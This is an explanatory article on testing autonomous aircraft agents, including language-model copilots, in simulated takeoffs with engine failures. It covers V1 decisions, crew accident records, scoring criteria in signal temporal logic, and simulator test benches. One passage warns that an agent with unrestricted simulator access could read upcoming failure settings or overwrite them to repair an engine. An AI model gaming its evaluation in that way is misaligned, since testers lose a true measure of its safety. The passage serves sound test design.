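# Testing autonomous aircraft agents in simulated takeoffs, with and without engine failure

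## How a takeoff works and what an engine failure changes

An autonomous aircraft agent is software that flies an aircraft through takeoff, or that does the copilot's work while a human flies. Engineers test it in simulated takeoffs, both ordinary ones and ones where an engine fails. Simulators are especially suited to engine failures because practising them in real aircraft has killed people. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)* (AIA/AECMA, 1998), a study by the American and European aerospace industry associations, lists 30 jet transport accidents between 1959 and 1998 in which the crew had deliberately cut back one or more engines for training, including 11 on takeoff.

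Some agents follow rules written by a programmer, such as closing the throttles and braking if an engine fails early in the takeoff run. Others are learned controllers, usually neural networks, trained on recorded or simulated flights, so nobody can tell what they will do just by inspecting them. An agent can also be a language model, which receives flight data and procedures as text and returns a callout or a command.

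A scenario fully specifies one takeoff, including the aircraft, the runway, the weather, and any failure and when it occurs. In a closed-loop test, the simulator sends the agent the current speed, heading and engine readings, the agent returns control movements or callouts, and the simulator calculates the aircraft's response and sends new readings. This cycle repeats until the aircraft has climbed away or stopped. An error made at 60 knots therefore still affects the aircraft's position at 100 knots. When an agent only answers questions about recorded flight data, its mistakes don't change the readings it receives later.

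### A normal takeoff

Two pilots share the work on an airliner. The pilot flying handles the flight controls. The pilot monitoring (called the "pilot not flying" in older papers) watches the instruments, makes the callouts and operates systems. The captain and first officer can each take either role.

The run begins when the pilot flying releases the brakes and advances the thrust levers. Jet engines need several seconds to reach takeoff power. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that most crews set thrust while the aircraft is already rolling, and that applying thrust slowly leaves less runway for stopping. The pilot monitoring usually makes the final small thrust adjustments, checks the engine gauges and announces that thrust is set.

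Many crews make a speed call at 80 or 100 knots, depending on the airline (80 knots is about 41 m/s). The call marks the start of the high-speed part of the run and lets both pilots compare their airspeed readings. The pilot monitoring then calls "V1", and calls "rotate" at VR. The pilot flying raises the nose, and the aircraft lifts off a few seconds later. Once the instruments show a steady climb, the pilot monitoring announces it and retracts the landing gear when the pilot flying orders it. AIA/AECMA consider the takeoff complete at 1,500 feet above the runway, or at the first reduction of power if that comes earlier.

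Callouts vary between airlines. The NTSB (1990), the US accident investigation board, found that most airlines required calls for thrust, V1, VR and V2 but differed on other calls, particularly those made during a rejected takeoff, when the crew abandons the takeoff on the runway by cutting thrust and braking. A tester therefore has to know which airline's procedures an agent is meant to follow before marking a missing call as an error.

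Five speeds organise the takeoff. Engineers calculate them from the aircraft's weight and configuration and from the conditions of the day.

| Speed | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VMCG | The lowest speed on the ground at which the pilot can keep the aircraft straight with aerodynamic controls, chiefly the rudder, after an engine fails |
| VEF, the engine-failure speed | The speed at which the performance calculation assumes that the engine fails, at least one second before V1 |
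| V1 | The highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, with the aircraft still stopping within the accelerate-stop distance |
| VR | The speed at which the pilot raises the nose |
| V2 | The minimum safe climb speed with one engine failed |

Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", which the FAA considers misleading. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will start braking at a higher speed. The decision has to be complete by V1, so the guide commends one large US carrier's rule that the pilot monitoring must finish saying "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches it. An otherwise correct V1 call that comes a second late is also a fault when an agent is in the monitoring role, and it is a serious fault on a short runway.

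### Stopping distance, going distance and the balanced field

Two distances depend on V1. For the accelerate-stop distance, the aircraft accelerates on all engines, an engine fails or another event occurs at least one second before V1, and the pilot begins to stop at V1. The aircraft then comes to rest under maximum braking with the speedbrakes up (wing panels that reduce lift and put weight on the wheels). The calculation for a dry runway excludes reverse thrust. For the accelerate-go distance, the engine fails at the same point, but the pilot continues on the remaining thrust, lifts off and reaches 35 feet above the runway at V2.

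A higher V1 lengthens the stop distance, because the aircraft brakes from a greater speed, and shortens the go distance, because the aircraft does more of its accelerating on all its engines. At one value of V1, the balanced V1, the two distances are equal, and that distance is called the balanced field length. Because a runway's length is fixed but an aircraft's weight can vary, the FAA guide describes the balanced V1 as the one that permits the heaviest takeoff from a given runway. Crews typically get this V1 from their charts or onboard computer. Twin-engine aircraft lose half their thrust when an engine fails, so one of these engine-out distances usually limits their takeoff. Four-engine aircraft lose a quarter, so their limit is more often the all-engine takeoff distance, including the margin that the rules add to it.

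The stopping calculation must also allow for the time the crew takes to switch from accelerating to braking. Test pilots typically do this in a second or less, but they know in advance that they are going to stop. Certification programmes have therefore added time for ordinary crews. One method adds the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at constant speed. According to the FAA, such allowances typically make the published distance 400 to 600 feet longer than the test pilots achieved. The allowances do not include time to decide whether to stop.

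A simplified example shows how little room there is. The figures are illustrative and belong to no real aircraft. Suppose that an aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s², has a V1 of 70 m/s (136 knots), rolls for two seconds at constant speed once the stop begins, and then brakes at 3 m/s². If *V* is the speed at which the stop begins, the total distance in metres is

*V*² / (2 × 2) + 2*V* + *V*² / (2 × 3)

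| | Stop begun at 70 m/s | Stop begun at 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1,225 m | 1,406 m |
| Two seconds at constant speed | 140 m | 150 m |
| Braking | 817 m | 938 m |
| Total | about 2,180 m | about 2,490 m |

On a 2,300 m runway, a stop from V1 succeeds with about 120 m to spare, but a stop from 75 m/s fails. In the second case, the aircraft has 744 m left to brake after accelerating and rolling, and it leaves the end of the runway at √(75² − 2 × 3 × 744), or about 34 m/s (66 knots). The aircraft reaches 75 m/s two and a half seconds after V1, and the spare 120 m is used up about one second after V1.

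The example leaves out wind, slope, a wet surface, reverse thrust and the loss of acceleration after the engine fails, but its orders of magnitude are still realistic. According to the FAA, a heavy jet near V1 typically travels at 200 to 300 feet per second and accelerates at 3 to 6 knots per second. The FAA estimates that a delay of a second or two uses up several hundred feet of runway.

### What the crew does when an engine fails

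Below about 80 knots, the crew stops the takeoff for almost any problem. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, a report from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, van Es (2010) found that operators set this threshold between 70 and 100 knots, most often at 80 or 100. Stopping distance is rarely a problem at these speeds, but keeping the aircraft straight can be. Below VMCG, the rudder has too little airflow to counter the turning force of the working engine, and the aircraft may go off the side of the runway if the pilot leaves that engine at takeoff thrust. Closing both thrust levers removes the turning force. A simulated failure at 60 knots therefore mainly tests how quickly the agent cuts thrust and how well it steers.

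Between the threshold and V1, crews still reject the takeoff for an engine failure or anything that affects safe handling of the aircraft, but they continue despite lesser faults. Many modern aircraft help by suppressing minor warnings, typically from 80 knots until 1,500 feet. To reject, the pilot applies full brakes while pulling the thrust levers to idle, raises the speedbrakes, selects reverse thrust and keeps braking until the aircraft stops. Some aircraft have automatic brakes that apply full pressure when all the thrust levers return to idle, but usually only above 85 to 90 knots. An agent that rejects at 80 knots and relies on them may therefore get no braking.

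If an engine fails after V1, the crew continues the takeoff. The pilot flying holds the aircraft straight with rudder, accelerates on the remaining engine, raises the nose at VR and climbs at V2 or slightly above. The climb can be very shallow. The FAA puts it at only 350 to 500 feet per minute at the greatest weight the climb rules allow. Steering takes less effort at high weights than crews remember from training, because simulator sessions often use a lightly loaded aircraft, whose V1 is closer to the minimum control speed. Crews normally wait until the aircraft is climbing steadily before they identify the failed engine and shut it down.

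A small timing error around V1 matters more when the crew stops than when it continues. On a runway of exactly the required length, an aircraft that begins to stop one second too late runs off the end. If the engine instead fails two seconds before V1 rather than one, and the crew continues, the FAA estimates that the aircraft still crosses the end of the runway at 15 to 30 feet, rather than 35. Pilots are therefore generally advised to favour continuing once the aircraft is fast, unless it is unsafe or unable to fly. Van Es gives the failure of several engines, or a nose that will not come up, as examples.

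The exception is hard to apply and to score. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer rejected the takeoff after V1 because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. It stopped 500 m before the end of a 3,000 m runway, with no damage or injuries. The Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned his decision, although it considered rejecting above V1 a bad idea in principle. OPSGROUP, a trade site for flight operators, cites a 2017 MD-83 accident as a case where rejecting above V1 was right. So whether a takeoff ends safely does not establish whether the decision was sound. The FAA's guide likewise calls any decision that ends without injury or damage "successful", even if it was not the best one available.

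Engines can also fail without losing all thrust. In one event from the FAA guide, the right thrust lever stuck at partial power early in the run while the left moved normally. The captain tried to reject the takeoff, but he could not bring the right lever back to idle and saw that the lightly loaded aircraft was accelerating fast. He advanced the left engine and took off, shut the right engine down on the approach and landed normally. A rule such as "never continue once a reject has begun" is nearly always right, but it would have been wrong in this case.

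### How human crews have done

Rejected takeoffs are uncommon, but their exact rate is unknown. The FAA estimates one in 3,000 takeoffs for Western-built jets and acknowledges that comprehensive records do not exist. Van Es estimates one in 1,800, based on occurrences that pilots reported. The two sources are closer on speed. In the FAA's data, over 75% of rejects begin at 80 knots or less and about 2% above 120 knots. In van Es's data, 56% begin below 60 knots and almost 90% below 100. The FAA's figures imply that a reject from above 120 knots happens about once in 150,000 takeoffs, so a tester who sampled scenarios at the rate airlines meet them would hardly ever see one.

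These rare events cause most of the harm. By the end of 2003, the FAA had counted 97 cases in which a jet ran off the end of the runway after a rejected takeoff, or about one in 4.5 million takeoffs. Fifty-seven were accidents, which killed more than 400 people, and 40 were serious incidents. In 55% of the cases, the crew began to stop above V1. About a third happened on wet or contaminated runways. Only about a fifth started with an engine failure or engine warning; the rest started with burst tyres, vibration, warning lights, loading errors or steering trouble. The FAA judged that the aircraft could have continued and landed safely in roughly 52% of the cases, but acknowledged that no analyst can be certain of that afterwards.

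The count cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only rejected takeoffs that went wrong. When a crew feels a tyre fail near V1, continues and lands without trouble, the event rarely becomes known outside the airline. Showing that an agent decides better than human crews would require those cases too.

Van Es studied a narrower set of events across a wider range of aircraft, including turboprops: 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began the stop after V1. In 90% of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. He examined whether a 1993 industry training package had helped. The rate of such events fell by about 25% afterwards, but engines, tyres and maintenance may also have improved, and newer aircraft suppress more warnings. His figures do not clearly show that crews' decisions improved. The share he judged wrong fell from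 51% to 44%, but the share he judged correct also fell, from 33% to 32%, and the share he could not judge rose from 16% to 24%.

Slow reactions account for part of the record. In 11% of the later cases, the crew decided to stop before V1 but acted after it. Van Es cites a 1970 simulator study by the airline Qantas, in which pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. The first call came within two seconds of the failure in 86% of cases. The pilot then took more than two further seconds to react in 35% of cases, and more than four in 17%. In another experiment, Harris and Khan at Cranfield University asked experienced pilots to reject takeoffs on command in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' average response became quicker as speed rose, then slower again near V1, where a delay is most dangerous. An aircraft accelerating at 3 to 6 knots per second gains 9 to 18 knots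 during three seconds of hesitation.

The division of work between two pilots can add to the delay. Most airlines authorise only the captain to begin a rejected takeoff, as the NTSB observed, yet in many of the accidents the first officer was flying, so the captain had to take control first. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes a takeoff from a wet runway at New York's LaGuardia airport in September 1989, with the first officer flying a Boeing 737-400. The aircraft drifted left, and the captain corrected with the nosewheel steering. The crew then heard a bang and a rumble. The captain took control and rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft ran into Bowery Bay. The FAA guide describes what is evidently the same accident, without naming it, and adds that nobody had made any speed callouts, that the reject began 5 knots above V1, and that the rudder trim had been fully left since before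 the run. Two people died. A small fault, a missing callout and a late transfer of control led to this accident without an engine failure, and an agent that shares a cockpit with a human could take part in all three.

The AIA/AECMA study, the fullest source on engine trouble, covers 79 events from 1959 to 1996 in which one engine on a large turbofan aircraft malfunctioned in a manageable way and the crew responded wrongly. Thirty were rejected takeoffs, of which 27 began at or above V1. The study concluded that every aircraft that had an accident after a reject above V1 would have flown satisfactorily if the crew had continued the takeoff. In another 27 events, the crew shut down or throttled back the good engine. Fourteen events were losses of control, some after a slow, quiet loss of thrust that the autopilot and autothrottle had masked.

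The most common trigger, in 63% of the events, was a compressor stall or surge, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine. At high power it makes a noise that the study compares to a cannon, and it may shake the aircraft. The engine may recover by itself. Few pilots had experienced one, in service or in training, and many thought the noise and vibration meant the aircraft could not fly.

Turboprop crews mostly made a different kind of error. Of 75 events, 63% were losses of control, half occurred during takeoff, and only one was a rejected takeoff. AIA/AECMA attribute the difference to runway length, since turboprops mostly use runways far longer than they need for stopping. Of the 26 losses of control that followed a failure on takeoff, at least 15 involved aircraft with an armed autofeather system, which turns the blades of the failed engine's propeller edge-on to the air to cut drag.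 The system presumably worked, but the pilots still lost control. The study could not establish why, and its turboprop data are thin because few of these aircraft carried flight recorders. An engine failure just before V1 on a short runway is a demanding test for a jet agent, but it may therefore miss the main danger for a turboprop agent, which comes after liftoff.

Training had left crews poorly prepared for most of this. In 1990 the NTSB found that simulator sessions almost always presented a rejected takeoff as the response to an engine failure at V1, although tyre failures led to more high-speed rejects than engine failures did. Some airlines also used scenarios with so much spare runway that a badly flown stop still ended on the pavement. In 1998 AIA/AECMA reported that many simulators reproduced engine malfunctions inaccurately or without the noise and vibration that had misled crews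 in service. Follow-up work, summarised in the FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009), produced new training material and an upgrade package for simulators. Engine and aircraft manufacturers analysed the most severe propulsion events of 2001 to 2012 for a report that the FAA publishes, and still found crew response to engine malfunctions among the main sources of risk, particularly outside the scheduled airlines.

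## Setting pass and fail criteria for a takeoff

Suppose an airline's manual contains this instruction: "If an engine fails before V1, stop. After V1, continue and maintain directional control." A pilot can follow this, but a computer cannot use it to score a takeoff because it does not specify which control movement counts as stopping, how soon the pilot has to act, or how far the aircraft may drift before the pilot has lost directional control.

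Rules written for people are generally too ambiguous for a computer to check. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" in a rulebook leaves the text just as ambiguous. It describes how Webster and colleagues checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against the British Rules of the Air. The team formalised three short passages of the rules, which run to about 15,000 words. Another group, working on German traffic law, had to define "endangered" precisely before a computer could check an overtaking manoeuvre.

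A tester defines events by combining signals that the simulator records, such as airspeed, height, distance from the centreline and the position of each control. For example, a stop begins when the agent first pulls back the thrust levers, applies the brakes or raises the speedbrakes. The definition of V1 that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes gives all three as examples of the first action. The tester then sets a limit or deadline for each event. "Maintain directional control" might become "stay within 30 feet of the centreline until liftoff".

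The resulting criteria fall into four kinds.

| Criterion | Example of a requirement | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Continue if an engine fails after V1 | The agent closes the throttles 10 knots above V1 |
| Timing | Take the first stopping action by V1 | The agent chooses to stop in time but acts two seconds late |
| Order | Retract the landing gear only after liftoff | The agent shuts down an engine before identifying which one failed |
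| Path | Stay near the centreline and climb at V2 | The agent continues correctly but runs off the side |

Each kind needs its own score, because the repairs differ. Retraining an agent's steering won't help if it steers well and decides badly.

The decision to stop or continue is harder to score than the manual's wording suggests, because a failure shortly before V1 leaves too little time to begin a stop by V1. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.107 Takeoff speeds* (2024) requires V1 to be at least VEF plus the speed that the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. *Mentor Matters*, a column from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that the manufacturer must use the same VEF for the stopping and the continuing calculation. If the engine fails between VEF and V1 on a runway that satisfies both calculations, either choice can therefore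 be safe. A test that required a stop for every failure before V1 would penalise an agent that had a quarter of a second left and sensibly continued. A better test would require a stop for failures before VEF and a continued takeoff for failures after V1, and would accept either in between, provided that any stop begins by V1.

The tester also has to define in advance when the exception for an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly applies in the simulator. For example, an aircraft could count as "unable to fly" if its nose has not begun to rise three seconds after the agent pulled the control column fully back at VR.

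### Limits from aircraft certification

Most of the numbers come from Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), the US airworthiness standard for airliners and other large aircraft. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, uses the same section numbers in its *Easy Access Rules for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), so European testers can find the equivalents easily, but they should copy each figure from the European text.

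In the copy of the US rules published by ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, section 25.109 sets the dry-runway stopping distance as the greater of two results. One calculation assumes an engine fails at VEF, and the other assumes all engines keep running. Both include the two-second allowance from the earlier worked example. The all-engines calculation matters for an agent that stops because of a burst tyre or a false alarm.

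For a continued takeoff, section 25.113 sets the screen height, which the aircraft must reach by the end of the takeoff distance, at 35 feet on a dry runway and 15 feet on a wet one. For a normal takeoff, the required distance is 115% of the distance to 35 feet with all engines running. *§ 25.111 Takeoff path* (2026), in the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of US regulations, covers the rest of the path. The eCFR's *§ 25.121 Climb* (2026) sets the gradients the aircraft must achieve with one engine out.

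| Quantity | Limit for a twin-engine aircraft | Section of 14 CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways deviation after an engine failure at VMCG | At most 30 feet | 25.149 |
| Speed at which the nose rises | At least VR | 25.111 |
| Screen height | 35 feet (dry), 15 feet (wet) | 25.113 |
| Speed during the initial climb | V2 before 35 feet, then V2 or slightly more until 400 feet | 25.111 |
| Climb gradient, landing gear down | Above zero | 25.121 |
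| Climb gradient, landing gear up | At least 2.4% | 25.121 |
| Available climb gradient from 400 feet | At least 1.2% | 25.111 |

A gradient is the height gained as a percentage of the distance flown. At 148 knots, a 2.4% gradient is a climb of about 360 feet per minute. With the gear up, the required gradient rises to 2.7% for aircraft with three engines and 3.0% for those with four.

Takeoffs in fog need further limits, because pilots may have to steer by a guidance display when they can barely see the runway markings. The FAA and EASA approve such guidance under separate criteria for low-visibility operations, and EASA's are in its CS-AWO specification. A tester whose operating domain includes fog should take the centreline limits from those criteria, because the 30-foot figure in section 25.149 comes from a test of rudder power and doesn't account for visibility.

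### Where certification limits do not fit an agent

Some certification limits are misleading when a tester copies them unchanged to judge an agent. Certification establishes what an aircraft can do with a competent pilot, but the tester already knows the aircraft's performance and needs to measure how well the agent uses it.

The 30-foot limit on deviation from the centreline applies at VMCG, the lowest speed at which the rudder can keep the aircraft within that limit after an engine failure. To determine VMCG, the test pilot may push the rudder pedal with at most 150 pounds of force and may not steer with the nosewheel. If VMCG is 110 knots and the engine fails at 136, the rudder produces roughly 50% more force, because aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed. A good agent should then deviate by much less than 30 feet. In a strong crosswind, however, a deviation of 35 feet might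 be acceptable. A tester can use the edge of the pavement as the safety limit and a much smaller deviation as a measure of steering quality. On a runway 45 m wide, an aircraft whose outer wheels are 4 m from its own centreline can drift 18.5 m, or about 61 feet, before a wheel leaves the pavement.

Other rules refer to human skill. Section 25.101 requires procedures that crews of average skill can carry out consistently and that allow for the delays operators can reasonably expect in service. EASA's *CS 25.101 General* has the same wording. Sogokon and colleagues consider such requirements impossible to formalise at present, but the requirements still matter when an agent works beside a human. For example, an agent in the monitoring role that announces an engine failure 0.3 seconds before V1 may meet its own deadline but leave too little time for any captain to react.

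Section 25.109 adds two seconds at constant speed to the stopping calculation, but this does not allow an agent to react two seconds late, because a real aircraft keeps accelerating until the pilot acts. Published stopping distances are also cautious, since they are calculated with fully worn brakes, no more than half of any headwind, and no reverse thrust on a dry runway. A simulated aircraft with new brakes, a full headwind and reverse thrust can stop well before the end of the runway even if the agent acted too late. The tester therefore has to check the speed at the first stopping action as well as where the aircraft stopped.

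Section 25.111 also bars the manufacturer from counting on any thrust change by the pilot below 400 feet. This rule governs how the performance figures are calculated and does not prohibit crews from changing thrust. Some airlines let pilots increase thrust on the working engine after a reduced-thrust takeoff, so a tester who treated the certification rule as a ban would fail an agent for following the airline's procedure. Climb gradients can also lead a tester to fail an agent wrongly, because they depend mainly on the aircraft. If the agent holds V2 with the gear up and the aircraft still climbs at only 1.5%, the tester should first suspect the loading or the simulator's aircraft model.

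Certification supplies a usable tolerance for early rotation. The manufacturer must show that raising the nose 5 knots below VR does not lengthen the engine-out takeoff beyond the distance established for VR. An agent that rotates 2 knots early has flown imprecisely, but the aircraft has margin for that error and may not have margin for rotating 10 knots early.

### Writing requirements in signal temporal logic

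Once the limits are fixed, temporal logic provides a notation that a program can evaluate. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". As Sogokon and colleagues explain, linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to specify programs, handles only discrete states and steps. Signal temporal logic handles quantities that vary continuously, such as airspeed, and lets the tester attach a time window to each operator. If *v* is airspeed in knots, then

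□[0,10] (*v* ≥ 148)

means that the speed stays at or above 148 knots for the next ten seconds. Each kind of criterion has a natural form:

- **Decision:** (engine fails after V1) → □ (no stopping action)
- **Timing:** □ (speed reaches VR → ◇[0,2] nose starts to rise)
- **Order:** (gear lever stays down) U (aircraft airborne)
- **Path:** □ (sideways deviation ≤ 30 feet), from the failure until liftoff

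A true-or-false result treats a deviation of 31 feet like one of 300. Signal temporal logic therefore also has a robustness value, written *ρ*, which measures how comfortably a run met a requirement or how badly it missed. For a simple limit *v* ≥ *c*, the robustness at time *t* is *v*(*t*) − *c*. For "always", it is the lowest value in the window:

*ρ*(□[*a*,*b*] (*v* ≥ *c*)) = min over *a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b* of (*v*(*t*) − *c*)

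For "eventually", the program takes the highest value instead of the lowest. When two requirements must both hold, it takes the smaller of their values; when either is enough, it takes the larger. The run met the requirement if the result is positive and failed it if the result is negative. With a value of +3 knots, every recorded speed could have been almost 3 knots lower and the run would still have passed.

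A tester cannot directly compare robustness values in different units. Before combining them, the tester has to divide each by a chosen scale, perhaps 10 knots for speed and 30 feet for deviation, and the choice of scales affects which fault looks worst. Robustness values are also of little use for on-off actions, such as moving a gear lever that is either up or down. When such an action has a deadline, recording how many seconds the agent had left is more informative.

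### Scoring one engine-out takeoff

In this invented trace, a twin-engine jet takes off from a dry 2,300 m runway in still air, with V1 at 136 knots, VR at 140 and V2 at 148. The agent is the pilot flying. The right engine loses all thrust at 138 knots, just after V1.

| Seconds after failure | Speed (knots) | Height (feet) | Deviation (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 0 | 0 | Right engine fails; the agent leaves the thrust levers alone |
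| 1.4 | 140 | 0 | 3 | Aircraft reaches VR |
| 2 | 141 | 0 | 6 | Agent starts to raise the nose |
| 6 | 146 | 0 | 22 | Aircraft lifts off |
| 13 | 149 | 35 | – | Aircraft reaches screen height |
| 14 | 149 | 40 | – | Aircraft crosses the runway end; agent selects gear up |
| 24 | 145 | 160 | – | Agent has let the nose rise too far |
| 40 | 149 | 220 | – | Agent has lowered the nose and regained speed |
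| 66 | 149 | 400 | – | Aircraft reaches 400 feet |
| 75 | 150 | 460 | – | Agent shuts down the right engine |

The table's rows include the largest deviation on the ground and the lowest speed in the climb. The rule about shutting down the engine and the two-second deadline for raising the nose both come from the imaginary airline's procedures.

| Requirement | Kind | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
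| No stopping action after V1 | Decision | Met | – |
| Nose starts to rise within 2 seconds of VR | Timing | Met | 1.4 seconds |
| Nose stays down until VR | Timing | Met | +1 knot |
| Gear up only after liftoff | Order | Met | 8 seconds |
| Failed engine shut down only above 400 feet | Order | Met | +60 feet |
| Within 30 feet of the centreline until liftoff | Path | Met | +8 feet |
| At least 35 feet at the runway end | Path | Met | +5 feet |
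| At least V2 from 35 to 400 feet | Path | Broken | −3 knots |
| Average gradient of at least 2.4%, from gear selection to 400 feet | Path | Met | +0.4 percentage points |

The speed line has a robustness of 145 − 148, or −3 knots. All the requirements have to hold, so the whole run fails.

Failing the run for dropping below V2 may be too strict. For a typical twin-engine jet, section 25.107 requires V2 to be at least 1.13 times the reference stall speed and 1.10 times the minimum control speed in the air. With V2 at 148 knots, those speeds can be no higher than about 131 and 134 knots, so at 145 knots the aircraft was more than 10 knots above both. A tester could make 143 knots the safety limit and record V2 separately as a measure of flying quality. The same run would then pass with 2 knots to spare. Either choice is defensible, but the tester has to make it before seeing the results.

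### Why the final state is not enough

When the aircraft in this trace reaches 1,500 feet, it is climbing at a safe speed with its gear up and the correct engine shut down. A program that checked only that moment would give the agent full marks, even if the agent had earlier let the speed fall to 135 knots or closed the working engine's throttle for two seconds.

Safety-gated success closes this gap by counting a run as a success only if the agent met every goal and broke no safety rule at any point. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, define it for language models that act as copilots in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Goals describe the final state. Safety rules, which the researchers took from the aircraft's handbooks, cover the whole run. A run's outcome score is the share of goals that the agent met, or zero if it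 missed any goal marked as critical. Its safety score is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 otherwise. Then

success = 1 if outcome = 1 and safety = 1; otherwise success = 0

An agent that meets four of five goals, including all the critical ones, gets an outcome of 0.8 and a success of 0. An agent that meets all five goals after feathering the working engine's propeller also gets a success of 0, because restoring the propeller later does not cancel the violation. The simulator carries out unsafe commands without reporting the violation to the model, so the model cannot use the scoring as a warning.

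The definition has the same structure as what Sogokon and colleagues call a reach-avoid requirement:

(◇[0,*T*] Target) ∧ (□[0,*T*] Safe)

To pass, the aircraft has to reach the target within time *T* and stay safe throughout. Reaching the target is required because an agent that takes no action during a normal takeoff breaks few prohibitions but never gets the aircraft into the air.

The effect of the safety gate depends on the test. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, only 20 of 1,604 failed runs met every goal and failed on safety alone. The gate may matter more when the agent flies the takeoff, because the aircraft can recover from a brief loss of speed or direction before the run ends. Yuan and colleagues' safety rules also set deadlines in actions instead of seconds, for example by requiring a setting within the first few commands. Such deadlines work for a checklist, but they cannot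 detect a stop that begins half a second too late.

Their method of checking tasks also suits takeoff tests. Before accepting a task, they ran a program that did nothing, which had to score zero, and a reference solution, which had to meet every goal without a violation. If an engine fails after V1 and the agent does nothing, it will pass the decision criterion because it never tried to stop. It should fail the path criteria, and if it doesn't, the criteria are too loose.

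### Cases that are hard to score

A run fails if the agent begins to stop one knot after V1, even if the aircraft stops on the runway. In the previous section's worked example, each extra knot near V1 adds about 31 m to the stop. On a runway of exactly the required length, the aircraft would leave the end at roughly 27 knots. If the engine failed well before V1, the agent was right to stop but acted late, which is a timing error. If it failed after V1, the agent should not have tried to stop. The aircraft in the example gains about 4 knots per second, so recording its speed once per second is not enough to detect a one-knot excess reliably.

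If an agent stops needlessly with healthy engines, the aircraft will usually come to rest safely, especially from low speed, so neither the final state nor the path will show a problem. The stop is still a decision error, and a serious one at high speed. The tester has to judge it by the information the agent received. If a faulty sensor indicated an engine failure before V1, stopping was correct, even though the engine was fine. An agent that stops on every takeoff would pass all the scenarios with a failure before VEF, so the test also needs normal takeoffs. It needs many of them because human crews so rarely reject a takeoff.

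An agent may correctly continue the takeoff after V1 but then drift 70 feet sideways. Safety-gated success counts this run as a failure, and the separate result lines show that the steering needs work. If a human is flying and the agent is monitoring, the drift is the human's error, and the agent passes or fails based on whether it called out the deviation in time.

Some failures lead to an accident whatever the agent does. If both engines fail just after liftoff, with no runway left and buildings ahead, every agent will fail the test, so the result cannot show which agent is better. To identify such scenarios, the tester can restart the simulation from the moment of failure and try many different responses. If none of them avoids an accident, the scenario belongs in a separate group scored by harm. For an aircraft that will inevitably run off the end of the runway, a sensible measure is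 its speed as it leaves the pavement, since halving the speed removes three quarters of the kinetic energy. The search may miss a safe response, so the tester should revisit the classification if a later agent finds one.

Scoring a takeoff test only on whether the agent caused the accident would give full marks to an agent that did nothing once a crash had become unavoidable, even if braking could have made the crash survivable. Sogokon and colleagues report a similar objection to rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed for self-driving cars. Critics said the rules aimed to keep the car from being at fault, when they should have aimed to avoid accidents altogether.

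## Connecting the agent to a simulator and injecting engine failures

A test bench runs the closed loop between simulator and agent, and records the trace that the tester scores. Each cycle has five steps and lasts a fraction of a second:

1. The flight model calculates the aircraft's new position, speed and thrust.
2. The sensor layer turns these true values into the readings that the agent would get in the cockpit, including any errors.
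3. The agent receives the readings and chooses control movements or callouts.
4. The command layer passes the control movements to the simulated aircraft.
5. The log records the true values, the readings and the commands, all stamped with simulated time.

The agent and the scoring program need different values when an instrument fails. If ice blocks the tube that measures airspeed, the indicator might show 90 knots while the aircraft is doing 130. The agent should receive 90, and the scoring program should use 130. The commercial simulator X-Plane supplies both values through its datarefs, the named internal variables that other programs can read. According to X-Plane's *The "Airplane Modeling" Datarefs* (2008), datarefs that begin with "sim/cockpit2" give values after failures wherever possible, and those that begin with "sim/flightmodel2" give values before failures.

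The bench should pass the agent only a short list of readings. A running copy of X-Plane can have up to 10,000 datarefs, according to devleaks' *X-Plane*, and some of them hold the failure settings. An agent with unrestricted access could look up which engine is about to fail, or repair it by writing a new value.

Some test benches put another controller between the agent and the aircraft. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a planner chooses manoeuvres, an autopilot called ROSplane turns them into aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle movements, and a connecting program sends these to X-Plane. If the aircraft drifts off the centreline here, either the planner or the autopilot could be at fault, so the log needs to include the commands from both.

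### Choosing a simulator

FlightGear is an open-source flight simulator. JSBSim, which FlightGear can use internally, calculates an aircraft's motion without drawing scenery. A qualified training simulator is a replica cockpit, often on a moving platform, that a regulator has approved for training pilots.

| | X-Plane | JSBSim | FlightGear | Qualified training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal state | Thousands of datarefs | All properties of the aircraft model | Properties of the aircraft model and its systems | Often only the instructor's controls |
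| Speed | Normally real time | Can run faster than real time | Normally real time | Real time |
| Repeatability | Time step varies with the graphics | Fixed time step | Harder to control than JSBSim alone | Depends on the device |
| Cost | Paid licence | Free | Free | By far the highest |

Dimmig, Silano and colleagues (2023) left speed out of the detailed comparison in *Survey of Simulators for Aerial Robots* because it depends on the scenery, physics, graphics and computer. They advise readers to measure it themselves. A simulator's speed can determine which tests are practical. Ten thousand takeoffs of 90 seconds each take 250 hours in real time, but five hours at 50 times real time. JSBSim can run faster than real time because real-time operation is optional, according to the manual reproduced by ManKier.

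A tester can also combine simulators. *GymFG* (Wood, Sydney and colleagues, 2020) calculated the flight in JSBSim and used FlightGear only to display it. It could run many flights without graphics and show a few for inspection. One of its three aircraft was the Airbus A320, a twin-engine airliner.

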